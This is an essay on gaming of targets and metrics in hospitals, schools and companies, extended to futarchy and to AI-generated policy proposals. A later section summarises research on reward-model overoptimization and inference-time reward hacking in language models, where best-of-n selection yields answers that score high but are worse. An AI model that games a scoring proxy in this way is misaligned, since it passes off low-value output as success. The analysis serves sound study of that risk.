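England still manages hospitals by targets, though the targets are lower than in the 2000s. In its guidance for 2025/26, NHS England asked hospitals to deal with 78% of emergency patients within four hours by March 2026, and to have 65% of patients on the list for non-emergency treatment waiting no more than 18 weeks. The goals for March 2027 are 82% and 70%. In September 2025 the government also began publishing league tables of NHS trusts, which combine waiting times with measures of safety, patient experience, staffing and finance. A trust in deficit can't reach the top two of the four bands, however good its care.

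It is too early to know much about the tables' long-term side effects, but removals from the waiting list are again in question. In 2025 the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, pointed out that more than 200,000 entries a month were leaving the list without any record of treatment. Many are duplicates or belong to people who no longer need care, and the NHS has paid hospitals to find them. As with the removals that Propper and colleagues studied, a shorter list doesn't show whether hospitals corrected their records or lost track of patients who still needed care.

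Lowering the required percentage also changes which patients the target protects. A hospital can meet a 78% target even if the other 22% of emergency patients wait all night. The sickest patients are the most likely to be in that 22%, because they usually need the most time and many need a bed on a ward. Staff under pressure can raise the percentage more by quickly discharging someone with a sprained wrist than by finding a bed for someone who has already waited nine hours.

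### Cheating and the pass mark in Chicago

American schools offer evidence about outcomes that take longer to appear. In 1996 Chicago began making low-scoring pupils repeat a grade and putting schools on probation if too few of their pupils read at the national norm. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They searched for two patterns that rarely occur together without cheating: a class's scores rose sharply one year and fell back the next, and many of its pupils gave identical strings of answers, especially to difficult questions.

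Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because their method misses subtle cheating. After the 1996 reforms, cheating became more common in low-achieving classrooms but not in classrooms that were in no danger from the new rules. In 2002 the school district retested more than a hundred classrooms under supervision. Scores fell by more than a grade level on average in classrooms suspected of cheating, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers largely kept their gains.

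Most teachers didn't falsify anything, but they still had to decide whom to help. When a school's rating depends on the share of pupils who pass, the school gains from moving a pupil from just below the pass mark to just above it, but not from helping a pupil who improves and still fails, or one who is sure to pass anyway.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether teachers followed this logic. They compared Chicago fifth graders who took a state exam in 2002, just after the new federal law made the results count, with fifth graders who took it in 2001, when little depended on it. They matched pupils by third-grade scores. Pupils in the middle gained noticeably in reading and math, while those at the bottom gained nothing. The evidence for gains at the top was mixed. They found the same pattern after the city's own 1996 reforms.

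The average score rose in both cases, so a report that gave only the average would have recorded a success. The pupils harmed were those furthest behind, whom the reformers had most wanted to help. The metric covered every pupil and measured the right subjects, but because of its cutoff, changes far from the pass mark did not affect it. Counting each pupil's progress would remove the incentive this created, but it would also give teachers a reason to keep starting scores low.

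### No Child Left Behind and later earnings

No Child Left Behind, a federal law that took effect in 2002, required every state to test pupils yearly in reading and math and to penalize schools that fell short. A new law replaced it in 2015 but kept the yearly tests. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared states that had no penalties for weak schools before 2002 with states that already had them, where the law changed less. It used results from a national test that carried no consequences for schools, so cheating or drilling for the state exam could not easily explain the findings.

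By 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' math scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Eighth graders' math scores also improved, mainly among low-achieving groups. Fourth-grade reading did not improve, even though schools were just as accountable for it. The same law can produce both real learning and neglect, so the math gains don't show what happened to science, history or art, which the main measure left out.

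Pupils' later earnings are much closer to what parents want from a school than any test score is. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed pupils at Texas high schools in the 1990s until they were 25. Texas rated schools by the share of pupils who passed an exam, and raised the required pass rate over the years. A school could therefore be safely between two ratings one year and close to a cutoff the next, which let the researchers compare pupils who attended the same school under different amounts of pressure.

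The same exam, under the same state law, helped weak pupils in some schools and harmed them in others. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, pupils scored higher on the exam, more of them later finished a four-year degree, and they earned about 1% more at 25. Schools trying to win a better rating produced no benefit overall, and their low-scoring pupils later had less education and lower earnings. These schools had classified more low-scoring pupils as needing special education, which kept those pupils' scores out of the school's results.

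### When targets helped unmeasured outcomes

The emergency target and the pressure on failing Texas schools both improved unmeasured outcomes, and in each case the measured activity plausibly caused the improvement. Quick treatment can save a patient with a time-sensitive condition, and a pupil who learns more math has more choices after school. New eye appointments, by contrast, took clinic hours away from follow-up care.

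The effect of a target also depends on how easily staff can improve the number without doing the work. An ambulance dispatcher could record a nine-minute response as eight minutes. A Texas school that was just short of a better rating could reach it by exempting a few pupils from the test. A school with a high failure rate could not exempt enough pupils so easily, so teaching was a more reliable way to avoid a poor rating. If this explanation is right, designers should worry most about targets that people can nearly reach already, because a small trick is then enough to meet them.

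Propper and colleagues suggest three reasons why the waiting-time targets worked without visible damage. Most people agreed that long waits were a serious problem, so staff may have worked harder willingly. The government announced progressively tighter limits years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganize instead of looking for a quick fix. It also gave them more money, and a hospital that can hire staff can treat waiting patients without taking nurses from the wards. Stafford, by contrast, was cutting staff while trying to meet its targets. The fall in waits remained after adjusting for spending, but Propper and colleagues still expect reorganization to be easier when money is plentiful, so the same target could do more harm when budgets are tight.

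These explanations come from a handful of cases that differ in many ways, so they are better used as questions about a new metric than as rules. A designer can ask what staff would do if they were struggling to reach the target, who would be harmed, and whether anybody would record that harm.

English hospitals supplied much of the data used to rate them. A decision market would not correct these records, because its traders bet on the official figure. Hanson's safeguard of taking the median of several agencies' figures helps if the agencies collect their own evidence instead of all copying the same hospital's records.

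## How law limits profit-maximizing companies

Companies have pursued a single metric within legal limits for much longer than hospitals or schools have. Their metric is profit, or the share price, which depends on expected profit. *Shareholder primacy* is the view that directors should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders, which in practice usually means raising this metric. Laws on pollution, safety and fraud then have to protect most of what profit does not measure.

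### Friedman and the rules of the game

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for shareholder primacy. He argued that a manager works for the company's owners. In his view, a manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. Such a manager in effect imposes a tax and decides how to spend it, although nobody elected him and he has no special knowledge of what society needs.

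Friedman wrote that managers should make as much money as possible while obeying society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom." Futarchy also pursues its metric within rules, but Hanson's basic rule includes only the legal ones. A court can reject a proposal that violates the constitution, but not a lawful proposal that violates ethical custom.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that a company should serve its shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution damage would presumably want her company to do the same. Friedman's answer is that the company should earn the money and let her spend it on good causes. That works for charity, because she can donate as easily as the company can. It fails when the company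 profits by causing harm that nobody else can undo cheaply.

Suppose a dirty process earns $100 million and does $30 million of damage, while a clean one earns $90 million and does none. The dirty process gives shareholders an extra $10 million. Friedman's division of labor costs society nothing if that money is enough to repair the damage, but if repairs cost $30 million, preventing the damage is $20 million cheaper.

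In Hart and Zingales's model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ between zero (she ignores it) and one (she counts it fully). She votes for the clean process if

90 > 100 − 30λ,

which means λ must be above one-third. Yet the same shareholder will pay full price for shares in the dirty company if she had no part in choosing its process. Prices can therefore ignore a concern that would decide a vote. A decision market uses only the prices.

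Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such policies. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* presents this as having no downside, because selfish shareholders can vote down a costly proposal. Shareholder pressure can reduce pollution. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that companies targeted by environmental activist investors cut their toxic releases by investing in abatement, not by producing less. But people who drink the water a company pollutes may own no shares, and a shareholder vote protects them only as far as the shareholders care about them.

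### When a limit becomes a price

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a law, has a probability p of having to pay for it, and would then pay a penalty S. If it cares only about money, it breaks the law when

G > p × S.

For example, a company can save $5 million by skipping a legally required filter. If the fine is $20 million and the chance of paying it is 10%, the expected cost is only $2 million. A profit-maximizing company will therefore treat the fine as a business expense and skip the filter.

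Putting a price on pollution can be reasonable if the price equals the harm, because a company will then pollute only when it gains more than others lose. But the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught seldom equals the harm, and some laws, such as a ban on fraud, are meant to forbid the conduct even to companies willing to pay the penalty.

Delay lowers the expected cost of breaking the law. At an interest rate of 10%, a $20 million fine due in 20 years is worth about $3 million today, so a 10% chance of paying it costs the company only about $300,000. A company also can't pay more than it has, so a $20 million fine costs a company worth $4 million at most $4 million.

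### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont made Teflon using PFOA, a toxic chemical that persists in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 2003 its plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct a meeting in May 1984, soon after DuPont had found PFOA in nearby tap water. Executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste, or keep using it without reducing the pollution. They chose the last option and later more than doubled production.

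The table gives Shapira and Zingales's estimates of what was at stake.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from continued use of PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to local residents' health | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements DuPont later paid | About $100 million |

The health figure covers six diseases among 70,000 people and leaves out environmental damage, but it is still almost 20 times the cost of the incinerator. But for DuPont, ignoring any loss of reputation, the incinerator was worth buying only if the chance of having to pay was above about 19%.

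Delay explains most of this gap. DuPont paid about $1.1 billion in total, mostly in 2005 and 2017. If the whole bill had been due in 1984, even a 2% chance of paying it would have justified the incinerator. Shapira and Zingales estimate that paying ten years earlier would have raised the bill's 1984 value to $255 million and lowered the break-even chance of having to pay to 7.4%.

"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" argues that executives probably thought the chance of being held liable was below 19%, because the plaintiffs' eventual success depended on several lucky events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case, DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails, and West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs then spent settlement money on a huge health study. If these four events were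 independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

This argument is weaker than the cost comparison because the plaintiffs might have won some other way, and some of these events increased the payout more than they increased the chance of being caught. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties for late reports of chemical risks. Companies filed 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Many had evidently expected to go unpunished for not reporting.

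The documents also don't prove that anyone knowingly traded lives for money. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. But when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." A company that doesn't look for evidence can be both less likely to have to pay and less aware of the harm.

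### Liability that stops at the subsidiary

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied 6,953 parent companies to see how often liability fails to deter pollution. Under a 1980 federal law, polluters can owe the cost of cleaning up toxic sites, which averages $43 million for sites on the EPA's priority list. If a subsidiary can't pay, whether the parent has to pay depends on whether it is liable too.

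Before 1998, courts in some parts of the United States held parent companies responsible for a subsidiary's pollution if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court restricted this liability to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant. Akey and Appel compared plants in areas where the decision changed the law with plants in areas that already had a narrow rule. They accounted for differences between parent companies and between chemicals.

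Over the next five years, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Abatement through changes in production, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15% to 17%. Output and employment barely changed, so the affected plants polluted more because they did less to prevent it. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, as one would expect if parent companies were responding to the new protection.

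Suppose a subsidiary has $10 million in assets and a 50% chance of facing a $43 million cleanup. The expected loss to society is $21.5 million, but a parent company that can lose only the subsidiary's assets has an expected loss of $5 million, so it won't spend $8 million on prevention. The measured effect was modest, so other laws or concern for reputation probably still restrained most plants.

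### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the American limit on nitrogen oxides in official tests but exceeded it on the road. Regulators tested the cars in a laboratory, where Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the emissions controls fully on. In ordinary driving, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers from West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by driving cars with portable instruments on board, and the EPA accused the company in September 2015.

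A limit enforced through a test becomes another metric that people can game. Checking more cars in the same laboratory would only have produced more passes. The European Union added road tests in 2017, which made this trick harder.

The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, or roughly €2,700 for each of the 11 million cars with the software. A company that foresaw this would hardly have taken the risk. In the simple inequality, a company is a single decision-maker, but an engineer or manager may care more about meeting this year's deadline than about a fine that shareholders will pay after he has left.

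### Fines, prison, disclosure and wider duties

Shapira and Zingales warn that larger fines, the obvious remedy, also increase the reward for hiding evidence. They would rather make payment faster and detection more likely. For example, courts could add compound interest to delayed damages, and insiders who expose pollution could receive a share of the penalty. American law already gives a 15% share to people who successfully sue over fraud against the government. The same share of DuPont's payments would have been about $170 million. However, the whistleblower program the Justice Department launched in 2024 doesn't cover pollution.

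Prison punishes people who would never pay the company's fine themselves, but criminal law deters deliberate cheating better than it deters a failure to ask questions. American judges imprisoned two Volkswagen employees, and a German court convicted four former managers in 2025. Prosecutors were helped in proving intent by the fact that somebody had to design the software that cheated on emissions tests. At DuPont, the documents that Shapira and Zingales reviewed contain no sign that the chief executive or directors took an active part in the company's pollution.

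Disclosure can help regulators, victims and shareholders, but its value depends on who produces the information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left companies to report substantial risks from chemicals already in use, and DuPont reported PFOA under several different names. Since 2016 the EPA has had to assess existing chemicals itself. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, had become more willing to give shareholders access to internal records, and shareholders investigating Boeing's handling of air safety obtained 44,000 documents. But in 2025 the state legislature narrowed the right to inspect such records.

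Another approach is to make directors serve employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. In 2019 the heads of 181 large American companies signed a Business Roundtable statement promising to serve all these groups. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign, and 47 of the 48 that answered said their boards had not. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found that many of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first, which makes it less likely that the chief executives saw no need for approval because their companies already served everyone.

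With Kobi Kastiel, they then examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states that allowed directors to consider other groups' interests. Directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but rarely any protection for workers or communities. A sale is a hard test because directors who are about to leave have less reason to protect relationships, but it is also when employees most need directors to consider their interests.

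Colin Mayer, an economist at Oxford, replied that companies don't have to choose between shareholders and everyone else. He wants them to commit to a purpose and to profit from solving problems, not from causing them. The evidence on optional duties doesn't refute this, because a binding commitment might work better, but someone must be able to enforce it. Delaware's public benefit corporations must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people they affect. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for breaching this duty, so a neighbor whose well it pollutes can't sue on that ground.

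### Companies that change the limits

Friedman's proviso requires a company to obey the rules, but doesn't forbid it to lobby for weaker ones. DuPont helped shape the 1976 law, which presumed that chemicals already in use, including PFOA, were safe. It later hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with regulators. When a farming family sued over dead cattle, DuPont and the regulator appointed a joint team to investigate, and the acceptable level of PFOA rose from 1 part per billion to 150. In 2024 the EPA set its limit for PFOA in drinking water at 0.004 parts per billion.

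Such efforts can be excellent investments. With expected penalties worth $100 million, every percentage point that DuPont could take off its chance of paying was worth $1 million to its shareholders. (Companies also lobby over tax, where many already cut their bills without breaking any law.)

Hanson's basic rule stops proposers from tampering with the metric, but not with the limits around it. A proposal to cap pollution fines or give polluters ten more years to appeal doesn't change the definition of income. If traders expect it to raise incomes, the market will approve it. A designer should therefore prevent the decision market from changing how limits are enforced, including the budget and deadlines for enforcement.

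### Limits for a decision market

Fines work better on companies than on governments, because a fine on a region for a policy that poisons its river falls on the same residents who drink the water. Limits on a region's policies need to apply before the policies are adopted, as they do for new medicines, which companies must test before selling. Shapira and Zingales suggest demanding proof of safety for chemicals that persist, while allowing those that break down until someone shows that they are harmful. The rules of a decision market could likewise require stronger evidence when harm would be hard to reverse. Shapira and Zingales concede that Europe's more cautious approach has not yet controlled persistent chemicals well, so changing the burden of proof can't replace competent enforcement.

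The proposer should not be the only source of that evidence. Suppose that hiding a damaging study raises her chance of approval from 20% to 80%. With Hanson's $1 million reward, hiding it is worth $600,000 to her on average. If investigators expose one in ten approved deceptions, the penalty must be $7.5 million to cancel that gain, and few proposers could pay it. If investigators expose six in ten, a $1.25 million penalty is enough. The region could require that sum as a deposit before the market vote and use part of any forfeited deposit to reward whoever found the study.

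## AI-written proposals and AI forecasters

In a decision market, the people who write policies do most of the searching for high-scoring ones before trading starts. A proposer can draft a dozen plans, estimate each one's effect on the metric, and submit the one with the best estimate. Hanson's fee applies only to the plan she submits, so the discarded drafts require only the work of writing and judging them.

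AI systems make that work quick. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a commercial AI forecaster how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecaster returned an answer of 7%, with reasons, in five minutes. At that speed, a proposer could check 1,000 drafts in three and a half days, or in five minutes by running the forecasts in parallel.

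### The best of many drafts

Suppose the forecast scores for a proposer's drafts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 drafts then scores 1.54 on average, the best of 1,000 scores 3.24, and the best of a million scores 4.86. Increasing the number of drafts 100,000-fold, from 10 to a million, roughly triples the average best score.

Whether residents benefit depends on how the forecast relates to what they care about. Let U be a proposal's true value to residents, M its effect on the metric, and F the forecast of that effect:

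F = M + error.

Assume that the error is unrelated to U and M, that everything follows bell curves jointly, and that the average draft neither helps nor harms. The best estimate of U from the forecast is then

E[U | F] = Cov(U, F) / Var(F) × F.

Because the error is unrelated to U, Cov(U, F) equals Cov(U, M), which is corr(U, M) × sd(U) × sd(M), where sd means standard deviation. Substituting this gives

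E[U | F] = corr(U, M) × sd(U) × (sd(M) / sd(F)) × (F / sd(F)).

The last factor is the forecast on a standard scale. For the draft with the highest forecast, it averages the expected best of n, so

**expected U of the top draft = corr(U, M) × sd(U) × (sd(M) / sd(F)) × expected best of n.**

The ratio sd(M) / sd(F) measures the accuracy of the forecasts. It is 1 when they contain no error and close to 0 when they are nearly all error. Traders would discount a noisy forecast before betting on it, but discounting every forecast by the same proportion does not change which draft ranks first. Only the correlation between value and metric among the drafts can be negative, so more drafts and better forecasts increase the benefit if it is positive and the harm if it is negative.

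The table works this out for a standard deviation of 10 points in true value.

| Drafts | Correlation +0.3, accuracy 0.5 | Correlation +0.3, accuracy 0.9 | Correlation −0.3, accuracy 0.5 | Correlation −0.3, accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.3 | +4.2 | −2.3 | −4.2 |
| 1,000 | +4.9 | +8.8 | −4.9 | −8.8 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.3 | +13.1 | −7.3 | −13.1 |

If the metric M has a standard deviation of one point, picking the best of 1,000 drafts with an accuracy of 0.9 raises M by 2.9 points on average, whether residents gain 8.8 points or lose 8.8. Residents therefore can't tell from the market price which has happened.

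The relevant correlation is among the drafts a proposer might submit, and it can differ from the correlation among past policies. It depends on what she asks the AI to write. It can also change sign over time, as it does in the four-good budget example once roads and the port have enough money.

A thousand drafts from one AI model are also less varied than a thousand independent drafts. If the forecasts for any two drafts have a correlation of 0.5, the highest of 1,000 forecasts averages 2.29 standard deviations above the mean, which a proposer could match with fewer than 60 independent drafts.

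### Where the bell curve misleads

In practice, more search can help at first and hurt later, because the proposals with the highest forecasts may differ in kind from the rest. The formula doesn't capture this, since in it more search either always helps or always hurts.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes AI systems that generate many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. The questions have checkable answers, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow separate distributions. When wrong answers' scores are lower on average but more variable, the highest-scoring answer tends to be right if the system generates a few answers, but wrong if it generates many.

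The same can happen with policies. Suppose half of a proposer's drafts are honest, with forecasts that average 1 point and have a standard deviation of 0.7. The other half game the metric, and their forecasts average 0 points with a standard deviation of 1. The draft with the highest forecast has about a 77% chance of being honest if it is picked from ten drafts, but about 61% if it is picked from 1,000 and 8% if it is picked from a million. A reviewer who compared a few typical drafts of each kind would conclude that honest drafts score higher.

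For the number of candidates at which the wrong kind catches up, Yano and colleagues give the approximation

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Here the estimate is about 260 drafts, but the two kinds actually reach even odds at around 4,000. The estimate is meant only as a rough scale, and designers should treat it that way.

### Experiments with best-of-n selection

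Most of the evidence on this kind of search comes from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They generated up to 60,000 answers, picked the one that a small model scored highest, and looked up its score from the large model. That "true" score first rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. The curve that fitted was

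R = d × (α − β × d),

where R is the gain in true score, α and β are constants for each small model, and d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which measures how far selection has moved from ordinary answers. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this curve using at most 1,000 answers and then tested it on 60,000, so it was a real prediction. Larger imitators had a smaller β and so a gentler decline.

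They noted that independent bell-curve errors alone could not have caused the fall, and mostly blamed answers unlike those the small models had trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a small model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

A proposer could also repeatedly revise her best draft instead of starting afresh. The closest equivalent in these experiments is reinforcement learning, which changes a model step by step. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n selection did. For a given score from the small model, the two methods produced roughly similar true scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

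In the experiment in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), extra candidates improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse. The scorers' average rank correlations with the model that stood in for the truth were low but positive, from 0.19 to 0.36. For correlations of that size, the bell-curve formula wrongly predicts that more search would always have helped.

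Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly broad conditions, as selection gets stricter, the true score keeps rising, keeps falling, or reverses direction once. In one test they took 60,000 answers and made the scorer exactly right except among the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates to choose from, a well-tuned rule that did not always take the top score did 10% better than one that always did. Someone who checked 20 random answers would have had a better than one in three chance of finding nothing wrong.

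The bell curve still describes part of this well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers and used them to choose among up to 8,192 candidates. The highest achievable true score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it would when choosing among draws from a bell curve using noisy evidence. In the paper's theory, a searcher's knowledge of true quality also limits her gain, however many candidates she has. AI can quickly multiply a region's draft proposals, but the region still has to learn what its residents value through slower means such as surveys and hearings.

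### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

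These results are less decisive than they look. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the old baseline does make it less certain. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens the tournaments to exhibition matches. He says AI agents are still sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections, but he thinks they are close to skilled humans, largely because they can do a week of his research in half an hour.

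Dominus (2026) looked at the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price. By August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them did worse than the price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Traders have still made money with AI. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was among the best returns in Kalshi's history, so luck probably played a part, as it does for the best of many drafts.

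Decision markets need a harder kind of forecast, because every price is conditional on whether the region adopts a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. An AI could try to isolate a policy's effect by forecasting every combination of other relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is tedious for a person but feasible for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but no study shows how well it works. AI forecasts that reach decades ahead are also largely untested.

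Adding traders may not reduce errors if they all consult the same few models. Astral Codex Ten points out that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. When traders share a mistake, averaging their bets doesn't remove it from the price. Nobody has measured how accurately AI forecasts the effects of public policies, so the accuracy of 0.9 in the table is a possibility to plan for.

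### AI systems that design policies

There is much less evidence on AI that writes policies. A rater can judge an AI's answer in minutes, but a policy's effect on a river may take years to appear. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic says advanced models can now also come up with their own questions about the future. Mantic has worked for the British government, which shows demand for the technology but is little evidence of whether AI-written policies would serve residents well.

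Real decision markets have so far chosen among few options. *Futarchy in decentralized science*, by Weidener and Shilina, describes a contest in which the cryptocurrency network Optimism used conditional markets to rank 23 grant candidates and funded five. The best of 23 independent draws from a bell curve averages only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so we can learn little from contests of that size about the best of a million. Weidener and Shilina also applied futarchy to past decisions of a research-funding DAO and found that it would have produced the same decision every time. However, they ran no markets and estimated the policies' effects themselves, already knowing the outcomes.

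The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it causes. The same method could test AI-written policies. An AI could write 1,000 policies for a simulated country whose metric is its treasury, and the researchers could run each one and record how it affected citizens' contentment. This would show whether the highest-scoring policies harm contentment more than middling ones do. A game has far fewer things to harm than a real region, so finding harm would be more informative than finding none.

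### Better forecasts can help or hurt

Better forecasts help most when cruder ones err in a harmful direction. The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to true value, but a trader who overlooks public anger will overrate the policies that residents hate. For example, looser discharge permits might raise incomes at first, then lower them if residents force a repeal and the factories that relied on the permits close.

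Suppose that true value has a correlation of +0.3 with the effect on the metric and −0.3 with the forecasting error, and that the effect and the error have equal spreads. The two correlations cancel, so the draft with the highest forecast out of 1,000 is worth nothing to residents on average. A forecaster who removed the error completely would raise the average value of the chosen draft to 9.7 points. But better forecasting only helps with harm that lowers the metric before the bets pay out. For example, a repeal in the third year doesn't affect the payout of a bet on income in the second year.

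AI also reduces the work of forecasting values that the metric omits. For every proposal, the region could order forecasts of fish numbers, refused protest permits and complaints about care. Somebody still has to record these things, or nobody can check the forecasts. The forecast about respiratory infections had this problem because the United States does not routinely count colds across its population.

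But forecasting errors sometimes protect residents. Human traders might not notice that a 300-page plan to reorganize a housing office would drive poorer residents out of the region and so raise average income. They would price the plan at about 100, and it would fail. An AI forecaster that reads every page could find the gain and bid the price up. At a correlation of −0.3, the expected loss from the best of 1,000 drafts is 4.9 points when accuracy is 0.5 and 8.8 points when it is 0.9. Marklund and colleagues describe this danger of harm caused by competence.

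*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every candidate correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n selection. This is reassuring only if the scorer ranks policies by their true value, and a perfect forecaster of income ranks them by income. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson imagines a government that reliably achieves any feasible goal it is given, and he expects this to matter even if powerful AIs arrive soon. Values left out of the goal matter more as such a government becomes more reliable.

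A region can roughly estimate the correlation by asking a panel of residents to rate a sample of drafts without seeing the forecasts. If 100 random drafts show a correlation of 0.3, the true figure probably lies between about 0.1 and 0.5. The panel should also rate the drafts with the highest forecasts, because proposers will submit those and a random sample will contain few of them.

### Who may submit, how many, and what they disclose

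Many research-funding DAOs let only token holders submit proposals, according to Weidener and Shilina. This rule excludes outsiders but doesn't affect how hard a token holder searches. A region could instead require each proposal to name everyone who wrote it, paid for it or stands to profit from it, and apply any limit on submissions to them as a group. Otherwise, a company limited to ten proposals a year could set up twenty subsidiaries and submit two hundred.

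A limit on submissions keeps proposals few enough for people to read and reduces how many harmful policies can pass. It doesn't limit the search behind each proposal, since each of ten submissions could be the best of 100,000 drafts. Even an enforceable limit that cut drafts from a million to 1,000 would lower the expected best score only from 4.86 to 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which removes a third of the harm. Changing what proposers search for can do more, because the harm is proportional to the correlation between a draft's score and its harm. The region could require a proposer to forecast each draft's effects on the river, assembly and care, and discard drafts that do badly, though she may then find drafts that cause harm outside that list.

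Disclosure matters for the same reason that Dominus corrected for 527 tests. If 527 worthless forecasters each have a 5% chance of passing a test, about 26 will pass by luck, and a reader who sees only those 26 will overestimate their skill. A proposer should therefore state how many drafts she considered, which AI systems she used, what she asked them for and how she chose among the results. She should also publish the runners-up. If one of them would have spared the river and its forecast was only 0.2 points lower, residents can ask why she didn't submit it.

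A proposer could lie about her search records, because drafting happens in private. The deposit that guards against hidden studies could also cover false search records. If a proposer keeps no records, reviewers could assume she wrote a million drafts. If she wrote 1,000, they would overestimate the expected best score by only half.

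## Putting a right in the metric or placing it outside as a limit

A proposer who can search thousands of drafts may find one that raises incomes by violating somebody's rights. Hanson offers two protections. The government can count violations and give them a large negative weight in the metric, or the constitution can let courts reject policies that violate certain rights. He allows the metric to include actions that people consider bad in themselves, so a wrongful arrest can lower it even if nobody loses income.

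If a right is given a weight in the metric, a large enough gain in income can still outweigh a violation. A right set as a strict limit is a side constraint, so it holds even if breaking it would reduce violations against other people.

### What a weight allows

Suppose the protest ban at the port would cause 40 wrongful arrests on average. The ban raises the metric by 2.5 points, so a weight of 2.5 / 40 = 0.0625 points per arrest exactly cancels the gain. At that weight, a proposal worth 10 points could cause up to 160 wrongful arrests before the metric fell. The ban itself would pass with a small change, since a version with 39 expected arrests would score slightly above zero.

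A larger weight makes each arrest more expensive. The table shows the effect of three weights in a region with no margin.

| Weight per wrongful arrest | Net score of the protest ban | Expected arrests that cancel a 10-point gain | Expected arrests that cancel the school repairs (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0 | 160 | 8 |
| 1 | −37.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | −3,997.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

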